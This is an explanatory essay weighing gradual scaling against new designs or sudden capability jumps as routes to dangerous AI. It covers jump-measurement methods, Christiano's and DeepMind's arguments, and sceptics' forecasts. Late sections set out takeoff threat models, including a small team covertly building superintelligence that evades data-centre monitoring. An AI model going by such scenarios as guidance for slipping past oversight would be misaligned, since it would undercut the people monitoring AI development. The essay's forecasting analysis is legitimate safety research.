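# Gradual improvement or discontinuous leap as the route to dangerous AI capability

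## What counts as gradual progress and what counts as a leap

AI laboratories improve their systems mostly in small steps. They add computing power, clean up the training data, adjust the training method, and release a somewhat better model every few months. Some people who study the dangers of AI expect this work alone to produce dangerous systems. Others think that somebody will first have to invent a different kind of system, or that the dangerous abilities will appear in one sudden jump.

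The essay *continuous takeoff is a bad name* ties this disagreement to whether anyone will know when dangerous capabilities are close. A laboratory that foresees an ability two years ahead can prepare tests and safeguards, while one that discovers it in a finished model has to improvise. Abilities are not getting easier to foresee. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI evaluation group METR, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

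Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people across nearly all intellectual work, though writers draw the line in different places. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan from Google DeepMind, set the line at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. In surveys, AI researchers have answered questions about a more demanding standard, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A system that cannot do physical work such as roof repair could meet DeepMind's standard but not the one in the surveys.

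A dangerous capability is an ability that would let an AI system, or someone using it, cause severe harm on a large scale, such as skill at attacking the computers that run a power grid. Google DeepMind tests for such abilities with tasks that stand in for the harmful activity, and sets scores at which misuse becomes a realistic worry. An AI system could be dangerous before it is AGI, because it could be very good at breaking into networks while still mediocre at law and accounting. A forecast of when AGI will arrive therefore may not show when AI will become dangerous.

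### Speed, performance and design

Arguments about AI progress often run together how fast it goes, whether performance keeps to its trend, and whether the underlying design changes.

"Takeoff" means the climb to AI far more capable than people, and calling it "slow" has caused confusion between smoothness and speed. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected a smooth climb, and his view became known as "slow takeoff". Raemon (2024), in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, objected that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than a sharp one. If AI helps to build AI throughout, each generation of systems makes the next arrive sooner. In a sharp takeoff, AI contributes little to its own development until near the end.

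A performance jump is progress on a measure far above its past trend, so a steep trend that stays equally steep contains no jump. This definition depends on the trend more than on smoothness. *Continuous takeoff is a bad name* points out that an S-shaped curve is continuous but very hard to extrapolate before it bends, while a staircase with equal steps is discontinuous but easy to predict after a few steps. Barnett uses much the same test in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, where takeoff is continuous if AI develops roughly as people would have expected by extrapolating from past progress.

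A design break is a change to a new basic design that small changes to the old one would not have produced. Improving mail ships, for example, would never have produced the telegraph cable. In AI, the old design is the current paradigm of large neural networks (programs that learn from data by adjusting a vast number of internal settings), improved by scaling computing power and data, by learning and search, and by better algorithms. According to Shah and colleagues, computer emulations of human minds and systems that make minimal use of learning would fall outside this paradigm.

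Reasoning models, which laboratories have built since 2024, are harder to classify. They work through a problem in writing before they answer, and their training relies heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Shah and colleagues place them on the same spectrum as ordinary chatbots, which makes them a refinement. Someone who considers the training method central to the design could reasonably disagree.

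Design and performance can vary independently, which gives four combinations. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases by the research group AI Impacts, includes a familiar example of each.

| | Performance stays on trend | Performance jumps |
|---|---|---|
| **Old design, refined** | Chess programs, 1984–2018: the best program's rating never ran more than ten years ahead of its trend | Empire State Building, 1931: another steel-framed skyscraper, but 19 years ahead of the trend for tallest structures |
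| **New basic design** | Transatlantic cables, around 1980: optical fibre replaced copper, and total bandwidth kept to its trend | First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858: about 2,085 years ahead of the trend for message speed |

People tend to forget that changes in design and jumps in performance can happen separately. A new design may start out no better than the mature one it competes with, and if users switch when the two are about equal, the performance record shows no jump. An old design can also jump in performance because somebody decides to build a much bigger version.

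### How to size a jump

AI Impacts measures a jump in years. Its researchers take the last value on record, work out how fast the measure had been rising, and ask how long the old trend would have needed to reach the new value. Then they subtract the time that really passed:

*size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly progress − years elapsed*

Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. That gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the jump is 95 years. Because this method subtracts the elapsed time, a technology that stands still for a century and then returns to its old trend line all at once has a jump of zero.

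AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* classifies a jump as substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and as large if it equals at least a hundred. A researcher also judges whether the jump is "robust", meaning a clear departure from a well-established trend. When earlier data are sparse or erratic, a new point can be far above the best-guess trend without being very surprising.

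When a measure rises above zero for the first time, the formula gives an infinite jump, because the old trend would never have reached the new value. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sets these cases aside for that reason. This exclusion is awkward for AI, since a dangerous ability might be one that no earlier system had in any degree. AI Impacts replies that an important new ability would generally move some broader, older measure too. For instance, an AI that could transform the economy should show up in the long-running record of how well people turn resources into profit. This reply is plausible for economic power but weaker for rare, catastrophic uses, which may leave no broad record.

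The method leaves two choices open, and either can create a jump or make one vanish.

Whether progress counts as a leap depends partly on the measure chosen. AI Impacts lists eight possible measures for the cotton gin, including cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, and the number of injuries to workers. The first atomic bombs were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosives when measured by energy released per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found, on weak evidence, no clear progress in energy released per dollar.

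In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should track progress by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training (lower is better). Another approach combines the results of many skill tests into one capability score. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The scores differ because much of o3's gain came from reinforcement learning after pretraining, which does not affect pretraining loss, as Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

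The reverse happened in 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times as fast. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that the loss (on a logarithmic scale) had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. By AI Impacts' arithmetic, one year at the new pace would put loss about six years ahead of the old trend. But two broad capability indices, METR's own and one from the research group Epoch AI, show no such break at that time, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers suspect that the indices also reward how well a model uses a long written answer, which loss does not capture. Someone who tracked only one of the two kinds of measure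 would therefore have missed either o3 or the 2026 break.

The other choice is which past trend to extend. If the slow growth of the 600-unit measure had sped up to 20 units a year over the decade before the last reading, a gain of 200 units in 5 years would equal 10 years of progress at that faster rate. The jump would then be 5 years instead of 95, which is too small for AI Impacts to report. Its researchers choose the trend by judgement. They expect a straight line or steady percentage growth unless the data clearly show something else, and they start a new, faster trend only after two surprises in a row.

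Whether progress counts as a leap depends on the trend it is measured against, and ships show this most starkly. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships made eleven substantial jumps between 1637 and 1876 relative to a linear or exponential trend, but none relative to a hyperbolic one, in which the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. The *Great Eastern*, a giant civilian steamship of the 1850s, was some 400 years ahead of the exponential trend but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one. For land speed records, the result depends on whether the history is split into periods. A single straight line through all the records leaves no jump of more than ten years' progress, while several separate lines leave four.

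Data on AI progress cover only a short period, which makes the problem worse. METR measures the task length, in hours of human work, at which a model fails half the time. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on these figures, reports that this length doubled every 7 months on METR's original estimate and about every 3.5 months among more recent models. A model that arrived 14 months after the previous best and handled tasks sixteen times as long (four doublings) would be 14 months early on the 7-month trend but on time on the 3.5-month trend.

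Whether progress looks gradual or sudden can also depend on whose systems the trend line includes. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that continues into late 2026, the forum writer nostalgebraist split Epoch AI's index by laboratory. The industry's best score began rising about twice as fast in 2024, but the change came from OpenAI's models. The scores of Anthropic's models accelerated by a similar factor only in late 2025.

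Distinguishing gradual progress from a leap always takes some judgement, but that judgement can be constrained. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight candidate curves to four measures of AI capability and scored each curve on how well it predicted later results left out of the fit. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best curve across those three was a pair of separate lines, with a one-off jump when reasoning models appeared and a trend two to three times as steep afterwards. A single straight line did best on the fourth measure, a set of coding problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Several other curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI declined to name a precise rate of growth.

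### Progress against time and progress against inputs

All of these trends show progress over time. One can also plot progress against the inputs to AI development (computing power, data and research effort), and the two plots can look quite different.

Suppose that a capability score rises by 10 points whenever inputs grow tenfold, and that inputs have been growing tenfold every two years, so the score climbs 5 points a year. A laboratory then opens an enormous data centre, hires heavily, and multiplies its inputs by ten in three months. The score gains 10 points in those three months, which is a jump of a year and nine months ahead of its trend over time, even though the relationship between inputs and score hasn't changed.

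Something like this may explain the 2026 break in OpenAI's loss. In a comment on the forum LessWrong (*gw's Shortform*), gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up the first stage of training. Once it solved the problem, two years of ordinary research and a stock of unused computing power took effect within a few months. gw offers this as the default hypothesis and does not claim to know that it is true. If it is right, the sharpest bend in the public record of AI progress reflects delayed inputs more than any change in how much progress a given amount of input produces.

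Inputs could also surge because AI systems take over the research. AI Impacts observes that each step in such a feedback loop is only a little faster than the one before, so strictly speaking there is no jump, although people living through it might not notice the difference between the two. This is why Shah and colleagues assume only that progress is smooth relative to inputs, not over calendar time.

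If a small team with modest computing power finds a method that doubles what every model can do, progress has jumped relative to inputs as well as over time. This is because research effort counts as an input, but the ideas it produces do not. Counting ideas as inputs would let anyone explain away any jump. Smooth progress relative to inputs helps forecasters only if they know the inputs, and outsiders often have to guess them.

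### Three positions

Some people think incremental engineering is enough, and expect laboratories to reach dangerous capability by scaling and refining the current paradigm. Others think this paradigm will fall short however far laboratories push it, so a new kind of design must come first. A third view is that capability will jump, with at least one advance carrying AI far above its past trend and making it dangerous. This view is separate from the second, because a new design could lead to dangerous capability without a jump, and the current paradigm could produce one.

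## The case that incremental engineering is enough

People who expect ordinary engineering to produce dangerous AI usually hold two separate beliefs. They think the current paradigm can produce such AI without a new basic design, and that progress will be gradual enough for people to see the danger coming. Paul Christiano made the best-known argument for gradual progress in 2018. Google DeepMind built its 2025 safety plan on both beliefs.

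### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of an invention is normally easier to work out how to build than the invention itself. If many people are trying, and the worse version is nearly as valuable, somebody will build it first. Christiano thinks this holds for AI because a system slightly short of incredibly intelligent would bring almost as much economic growth and military power as one that was. The most powerful AI would then arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed.

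Christiano turned this into a forecast about world output, the total value of what the world produces in a year. He expects output to double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. It currently doubles about every 25 years, according to Scott Alexander's essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, or just under 3% growth a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19% growth a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

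The forecast would be wrong if growth stayed near 3% until the year in which output doubled. It would also be wrong if growth ran at 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% in successive years and then hit 100%, because output would have risen by only 94% in the four years before the doubling. So Christiano is predicting something stronger than smooth acceleration. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

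Kokotajlo's check of past growth for AI Impacts describes a near-exception on a much longer timescale. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 without having doubled in the 1,200 years before. He does not count this as an exception, because output had doubled within an earlier stretch of 1,200 years, and the burst followed two centuries of decline.

World output may be a poor warning sign of dangerous capability, which could arrive before AI has added much to the economy. Christiano replies that his argument also covers other measures. He is willing to predict gradual change in AI's revenue, the jobs it does and its benchmark scores, and he asks sceptics to name a measure they care about more.

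The argument does depend on many people trying to improve the capability in question. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden leap, points to the short evolutionary step from chimpanzees to humans. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could greatly improve those abilities. AI companies, by contrast, work directly on making their systems useful. Christiano similarly argues that DeepMind's AlphaGo leapt past earlier Go programs because too few people had cared about computer Go to make the intermediate improvements. He would expect far fewer such surprises with trillions of dollars going into AI. That condition is now close to true, since Epoch AI reports that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year.

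Christiano's argument does not depend on neural networks. If many teams moved to a new kind of design, somebody would presumably build a mediocre version of that first too. He therefore gives a reason to expect some warning, but he does not show that current methods are enough to reach dangerous capability.

### Six claims for the current paradigm

Shah and colleagues take up that question in DeepMind's plan. They assume that the current paradigm will remain the main way of improving AI for the foreseeable future, and they look for evidence about the period up to 2030. They say this assumption could be wrong in two ways, because progress could stall before AI can do severe harm or a new paradigm could replace the current one. The first three of their six claims address a stall, and the rest address replacement.

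1. **Computing power, data and better algorithms drove past progress.** The computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. Algorithms improved as well. By 2019, researchers could match AlexNet, a celebrated image classifier from 2012, with one forty-fourth of the computation.
2. **All three can plausibly keep growing at about the same rate until 2030.** Sevilla and colleagues had looked for limits in electricity, chips, data and the time that each training step takes. They found nothing that would prevent a training run of 2×10²⁹ operations in 2030, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's.
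3. **That growth will keep making AI more capable.** This is mostly an inference from the track record, and Shah and colleagues describe the support for it as reasonable but uncertain.
4. **The current paradigm has a large head start.** Companies have built data centres and trained engineers for it, and a rival design could not use them as efficiently.
5. **While it keeps working, few people will fund alternatives.** Unproven designs are riskier and slower to pay off, and switching could strand expensive equipment.
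6. **No mature alternative shows similar promise.** Shah and colleagues admit that this is not decisive, because science has been through many paradigm shifts.

These claims depend on one another. Investors have little reason to fund alternatives while the current paradigm keeps improving. If its progress stalled, they would have more reason to, which would also undermine the case that the paradigm won't be replaced.

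The forecast also depends heavily on a broad definition of the paradigm, which includes almost any system that learns from data with a lot of computing power. Even a drastic new training method would count as continuation. This makes the forecast more likely to be correct, but less informative about how much the systems of 2030 will resemble those of today.

### Why a field with many parts rarely jumps

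DeepMind's plan also assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that progress is smooth relative to inputs. The main argument for this is that when companies spend billions of dollars a year on a goal, researchers split it into many subproblems, and a leap on one of them usually brings the goal only a little closer.

Some subproblems are complements, meaning a system needs all of them solved. Suppose an AI agent has to plan a job, carry it out and catch its own mistakes, and gets each stage right half the time. It will complete one job in eight. Perfecting the planning raises that to one in four, because each of the other two stages still fails half the time.

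Other subproblems are substitutes, so progress on any of them adds to the total, and surprises tend to average out. Suppose one line of research adds an average of 1 point a year to a capability score, with a typical swing (standard deviation) of 2 points. Twenty-five such lines, if independent, add an average of 25 points a year, but their combined swing is only 10 points because the individual swings partly cancel. Relative to average yearly progress, the swing falls from 200% to 40%, and in general it shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of lines.

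The argument is good, but it has two gaps. First, complements can produce a jump when only one of them is missing. If the agent's only weakness is that it catches its mistakes one time in ten, and it therefore completes a tenth of its jobs, fixing that weakness lets it complete them all. Second, averaging smooths progress only if the lines of research are fairly independent. Shah and colleagues assume that they are at least partly independent, but one idea can help almost everywhere, as training models to reason did. They add that researchers pick the easy gains first, which makes a single transformative insight harder to find as a field matures.

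They also name two exceptions. A big enough paradigm shift could create a new set of subproblems with its own rate of progress. A radically different training technique could also produce a jump within the existing paradigm, though they consider this unlikely.

DeepMind's plan can absorb some surprises, provided they meet three conditions:

- **Not too large.** A model should not go from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in one step. The harms that worry Shah and colleagues most involve complex plans, which take reliable performance to carry out.
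- **Not too frequent.** A company can respond to an occasional surprise with a crash effort, but it cannot afford to work that way all the time.
- **Not too general.** If only one narrow ability improves, the model's other weaknesses will probably limit what anyone can do with it.

The point about reliability seems too reassuring for some kinds of misuse. Someone attacking a computer network can often try again, so a method that works one time in fifty may be enough.

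### One assumption for the route, another for the warning

A fundamental change in design and a jump in performance can each happen without the other, so evidence for one of DeepMind's assumptions is not necessarily evidence for the other.

The argument that incremental engineering is enough depends on the current paradigm lasting until it produces dangerous capability. Its proponents also rely on continuous progress to give them warning. Shah and colleagues intend to extrapolate trends, prepare for the abilities that could plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale, and leave more distant ones for later. Recent proposals to pace AI development rely on a similar idea. According to Kaplan, Pachocki proposes that laboratories adopt common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.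 These limits protect people only if no dangerous ability appears unexpectedly between two of them.

The consequences of being wrong differ too. If the current paradigm stalls, Shah and colleagues expect their plan to fail fairly gracefully, because AI progress would slow sharply and the danger would recede. If another paradigm replaces it, many of their plans would no longer fit, and they say they would need to "fundamentally reconsider our approach". If capability jumps within the current paradigm, their safeguards might be the right kind but arrive too late.

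### How the forecasts stood in late 2026

The forecasts about computing power have mostly held. Shah and colleagues thought training compute could keep growing fourfold a year. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. It also reports that the largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt. A training run of the size projected for 2030 would need 1 to 5 gigawatts.

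Individual training runs are harder to check because laboratories usually keep their size secret. If training runs grow fourfold a year and reach 2×10²⁹ operations in 2030, the figure for 2026 should be about 8×10²⁶. The largest run known to Epoch AI, for Grok 4, used about 5×10²⁶, which is reasonably close, especially given this secrecy.

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that pushed the frontier forward, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), points out that Anthropic's most powerful models may still have used more operations. Either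 way, the gains fit within the existing paradigm, which includes better algorithms. But anyone who judged progress by the size of training runs would have underestimated it.

The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared that September. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 came from the same kind of reasoning training, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, one improvement within the current paradigm explains both speed-ups.

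Reasoning training is a useful test of DeepMind's three conditions. It was a fairly general surprise, since it raised scores on a broad index, but it mostly made the trend steeper. Doubling the rate of progress is a much smaller change than models going overnight from useless to reliable on all kinds of tasks. The record so far suggests that surprises can be general without being too large to manage.

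It is less clear whether progress has stayed smooth relative to inputs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's investigation that Anthropic had already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress twice as fast as before AI contributed much to the research. METR attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share falls below half after allowing for the extra computing power that Anthropic would have given its researchers for experiments. Both explanations involve a surge of AI labour or computing power, which are inputs, so both are compatible with approximate continuity. They also fit Christiano's expectation that AI would be mediocre at improving AI before it was great at it.

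His forecast about world output remains open. Output has not yet doubled in four years, let alone in one.

### Whether the current paradigm has a ceiling

A method can produce progress for years and then stall. The writer Gwern, whom Alexander quotes, gives the example of Go programs based on Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses moves by sampling many possible continuations. They improved for a while and then stagnated, and programs that use this method alone still do not approach human champions. The trend in Go continued only because AlphaGo added something new. Gwern calls progress "stacked sigmoids", a series of S-shaped curves that each flatten out, so the overall trend lasts only as long as somebody keeps finding new methods.

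Shah and colleagues say they have looked for a principled reason why AI should stop at the level of the most capable people and have not found one, though they do not claim to have proved that there is no ceiling. The best chess program had a rating of 3,643 in 2024, against a human record of 2,882, which gives the program an expected score of 98.8%. Chess is a narrow game, and this shows only that human ability is not a natural limit. But a ceiling would have to be quite low to keep people safe, because AI can be dangerous well before it matches people at everything.

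Gwern's picture can also support the incremental case. Reasoning training looks like a new curve that began as gains from earlier methods were getting harder to find, and it came from within the current paradigm. This does not guarantee that the paradigm will produce another.

A shortage of inputs could slow progress even if the methods have no inherent limit. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that laboratories will reach that length around 2027. They could then use more chips at once. But leading laboratories have been increasing their computing power faster than the world as a whole, and Epoch AI warns that this cannot continue once they use a much larger share of the total. After that, keeping up the pace would require the whole industry to add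 computing power faster, which would take dramatic economic changes. The steady growth in inputs forecast until 2030 will therefore be harder to sustain than the growth so far.

DeepMind's suggestion that its plan would fail gracefully if current methods stopped improving also seems too optimistic. Thousands of skilled researchers with a great deal of money would then look for something else to try. Serious work on a replacement would probably begin at that point, and a replacement would require DeepMind to rethink its plan.

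### Whether one design is starving the others

Perhaps no alternative looks promising because investment has gone so heavily into one design. If almost nobody funds other approaches, they will look immature whether or not they are any good, and the lack of strong rivals is weak evidence that the current paradigm is the best one available.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that as training becomes more expensive, companies have more to gain from switching to a design that does the same work more cheaply. Training costs have risen by 3.5 times a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so this incentive ought to be growing. Even so, Shah and colleagues expect the current paradigm to keep attracting the vast majority of research investment.

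People who expect incremental engineering to suffice can also accept most of the objection. They are predicting which design will reach dangerous capability first, and that may not be the best one. Depriving the alternatives of resources makes the current paradigm more likely to get there first.

This is a stronger objection to the expectation of warning. Christiano's argument works when many people are trying to build something, because somebody then finishes a slightly worse version first. In a neglected area there may be few such versions, and few people watching for them. A small group that made a neglected design work could therefore surprise everyone, although it would first have to catch up with rivals that had spent years refining theirs.

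## The case that a new kind of design must come first

Some researchers think laboratories could refine large language models (LLMs) indefinitely without reaching AGI. LLMs learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, and laboratories then add further training, tools and written reasoning. These researchers mostly accept that LLMs will keep getting more useful, but they claim that some particular ability is missing and that more computing power, data and training of the usual kind will not supply it.

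### What might be missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks the missing piece is a world model, an internal way to predict what will happen next and what an action would change. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* observes that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while driving systems still fall short of human reliability after enormous amounts of training. LeCun doubts that more text would help, because people write down little of what they know about the physical world. Predicting video piece by piece doesn't work well either, because a scene can continue in too many ways. He proposes a design that predicts an abstract summary of the next scene and plans by trying out actions in its model. An LLM that learned to handle unfamiliar physical situations as quickly as people do would be strong evidence against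 his view.

François Chollet, a former Google AI researcher, thinks current systems are poor at learning new things. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. With enough data, a developer can get a system to almost any level of skill at a known task, so scores can rise while the system remains a poor learner. In Chollet's test, ARC-AGI, the solver must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. He has also said that people will recognise AGI when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

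In the widely discussed forum essay *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) argues that LLMs cannot stay on course through a long, unfamiliar task. In his view, they are competent only at problems whose solutions appeared in the training data and at close variants of those problems. More training adds to the problems they can solve, which lets them fool people for longer, but their competence remains confined to isolated areas. He expects reinforcement learning to help mainly where answers are easy to check. He wrote that if AI solved mathematics, that might invalidate the rest of his predictions.

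Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, sets a more practical test, which is whether an AI can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. He thinks LLMs get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which brings them quickly to the level of existing human knowledge but offers no clear way past it. Children who grow up without a grammatical language will invent one together, as deaf children did in Nicaragua, but an LLM trained on data with no grammatical language would not. Byrnes, who studies the brain to understand future AI, expects AGI to come from something like the learning algorithm of the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. Nobody yet understands that algorithm.

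In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) argues that people still do the hard part. He lists 17 things that humans contribute to a language model's success, from the training data to the wording of the prompt, and only one that the machine contributes, adjusting the model's parameters. He calls this dependence "anthropogenic debt" and doesn't think scaling can eliminate it, because people would still have to define each problem and decide what counts as solving it.

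Roitblat illustrates the gap with a puzzle in which two opposite corners are cut off a chessboard and the remaining 62 squares must be covered with 31 dominoes. A computer could try millions of arrangements. But each domino covers one square of each colour, and the missing corners are the same colour, so the task is impossible on a board of any even size. Current models can repeat this insight because people have published it. Roitblat claims they could not solve an insight problem with no known answer.

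### Which predictions failed

LeCun made an unusually clear prediction in a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He believed that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object resting on it, because no text explains this. GPT-4 could answer such questions in 2023. Text evidently contains more about the physical world than LeCun supposed, although answering questions about objects is much easier than handling them.

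AI models took longer to solve Chollet's puzzles. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the third version of ARC-AGI in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70.3% in the standard one, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. Chollet had already changed his assessment in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 did well on the first version. He accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models could not. He attributed this to a search through possible chains of reasoning, which he saw as a departure from simply enlarging a language model. DeepMind's safety plan treats the same change as a refinement. Whether Chollet was right that LLMs needed a new idea therefore depends on whether reasoning models count as a new design.

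Chollet had also said, in a June 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years. He thought it had ended open publication at the leading laboratories and drawn attention and money away from everything except LLMs. Three months later OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so the advance that most impressed Chollet came from the company and line of research he had blamed. He could still be right about the designs that went unfunded, but nobody can check what they would have achieved.

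The sceptics' biggest surprise came in mathematics. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists AI results that include a proof that solutions to a version of the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, and a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers dating from 1859. Byrnes had used the problem, which resisted everyone despite a $1 million prize, to show that an important idea can go undiscovered for a long time. The example still supports his point, but it also shows that AI can now help to find such ideas.

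Roitblat's claim about insight problems no longer looks tenable. He reasonably argues that we can't tell from a correct answer how a system reached it, because the system may have memorised it, but a system cannot have memorised the answer to an open problem.

Ruthenis did not expect AI to solve mathematics. Much of mathematics remains open, so his condition has not strictly been met, but AI has come far closer than he thought likely. He also wrote in 2025 that software agents break down once a codebase becomes complex enough, but Genewein and colleagues cite the conversion of Bun, a 500,000-line programming tool, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. He expected reports of AI innovating on its own to prove misleading or cherry-picked, a view that is hard to maintain after the mathematical results.

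Byrnes predicted that LLMs would remain a mundane aid to researchers, like a search engine or a code editor. METR's finding that AI caused most of a recent doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress makes that hard to believe. Even if AI's share was below half, as one critic estimates, it would still be a much more powerful aid than a search engine.

### Which claims survive

Success is relatively easy to check in mathematics and software, where a proof checker can verify a formal proof and tests can show whether converted code still works. Ruthenis's claim that reinforcement learning will not generalise far beyond such fields has therefore held up better than his specific forecasts. Genewein and colleagues list a related bottleneck, the evaluation problem: nobody knows how to produce rapid, reliable feedback on general intelligence, especially once a system outperforms the people judging it.

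A narrower version of Roitblat's argument also holds. He points out that anyone who passed high-school algebra can solve *E = mc²*, and that Einstein's achievement was to formulate it. Similarly, people posed the Riemann hypothesis long before AI helped to prove it. But AI now does some of the work that Roitblat lists as human contributions. Genewein and colleagues describe automated methods for two items on his list, designing networks and tuning their training. They also report that models increasingly learn from computer-generated data and practice tasks.

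Current AI still lacks several of the abilities in question, at least in a dependable form. Genewein and colleagues say that current models are clearly limited in learning continually after training, carrying out very long tasks and planning robustly. No AI is known to have passed Byrnes's company test. LeCun has acted on his view by leaving Meta to found a company that develops world models.

But these claims are about AGI. AI doesn't need to be AGI to be dangerous, so it could become dangerous without a new design even if AGI requires one. Roitblat argued in 2025 that current models were too basic and too dependent on people to pose the risks that worry governments. By late 2026, however, AI had autonomously found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, according to Genewein and colleagues. Each flaw could let someone with limited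 access to a computer gain greater control of it. People can use the same ability to find flaws to exploit.

### Long notice or almost none

People sometimes take scepticism about LLMs as reassurance, and LeCun largely does. He said in 2024 that he expected gradual progress towards human-level AI over at least a decade, and probably much longer, rather than a single event in which somebody discovers a secret and switches on a machine. Chollet also doubted sudden takeoff in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, arguing that bottlenecks keep self-improving systems, such as science, from improving at a runaway pace.

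Ruthenis expects a discontinuous leap once somebody finds the right approach, probably in the 2030s. The approach might be entirely new or only a slight change to the design of LLMs, and by default he expects everyone to die less than a year later. Roitblat does not share that fear, but he too thinks progress could be discontinuous, because the necessary discoveries may not work at all until they are complete, and general intelligence may then be only a small step away.

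Byrnes gives the most detailed version of the sudden scenario. He thinks the new design will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, and he calls the stage before it does anything impressive "seemingly irrelevant". He expects the step from that stage to superintelligence (AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field) to take between zero and two years. The work might take no more than 30 person-years, whereas he says the same progress takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on LLMs.

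He also expects the new design to need very little computing power. It might learn from scratch and reach human level with a thousandth of the computation used to train leading LLMs in 2022. That is about 2×10²² operations, based on his figure for GPT-4, or roughly what a single gaming graphics card could do given enough time. A small team could afford that, and governments could not find the team by watching large data centres. The developers would have little reason to release early versions, so the public might see nothing before superintelligence existed.

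Byrnes bases this mostly on the human brain. A fairly small genome specifies it, and like Yudkowsky he stresses how short the evolutionary step from chimpanzees was. People with the same brain design went on to invent farming, science and rockets. He infers that general intelligence has a simple core. In his view, a system that learns for itself rather than by imitating people has to do most of the hard work before it can do anything useful, and the same method should then carry it past human level. For progress to be gradual, something would have to keep the design short of superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of research, while still letting it do impressive things, and Byrnes cannot think what that would be.

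A long reply below the essay suggests inefficiency as an answer. The first working version might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain, and researchers would need time to close the gap. Meanwhile, somebody with a huge data centre could run the inefficient version, or combine it with LLMs, and everyone would have advance warning. The reply adds that one could explain the core of modern LLMs in about 30 pages, yet developing them took years.

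Go programs give a rough idea of how much more computation the remaining improvement would take. The reply estimates that AlphaZero, which taught itself the game, would have needed 30 to 300 times more computation to go from skilled amateur to strongly superhuman. For AI that is matching the best people, its estimate is a slower gain of about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for each tenfold increase in computation. If that rate held for the full 5.5 standard deviations, the improvement would take about 40,000 times more computation.

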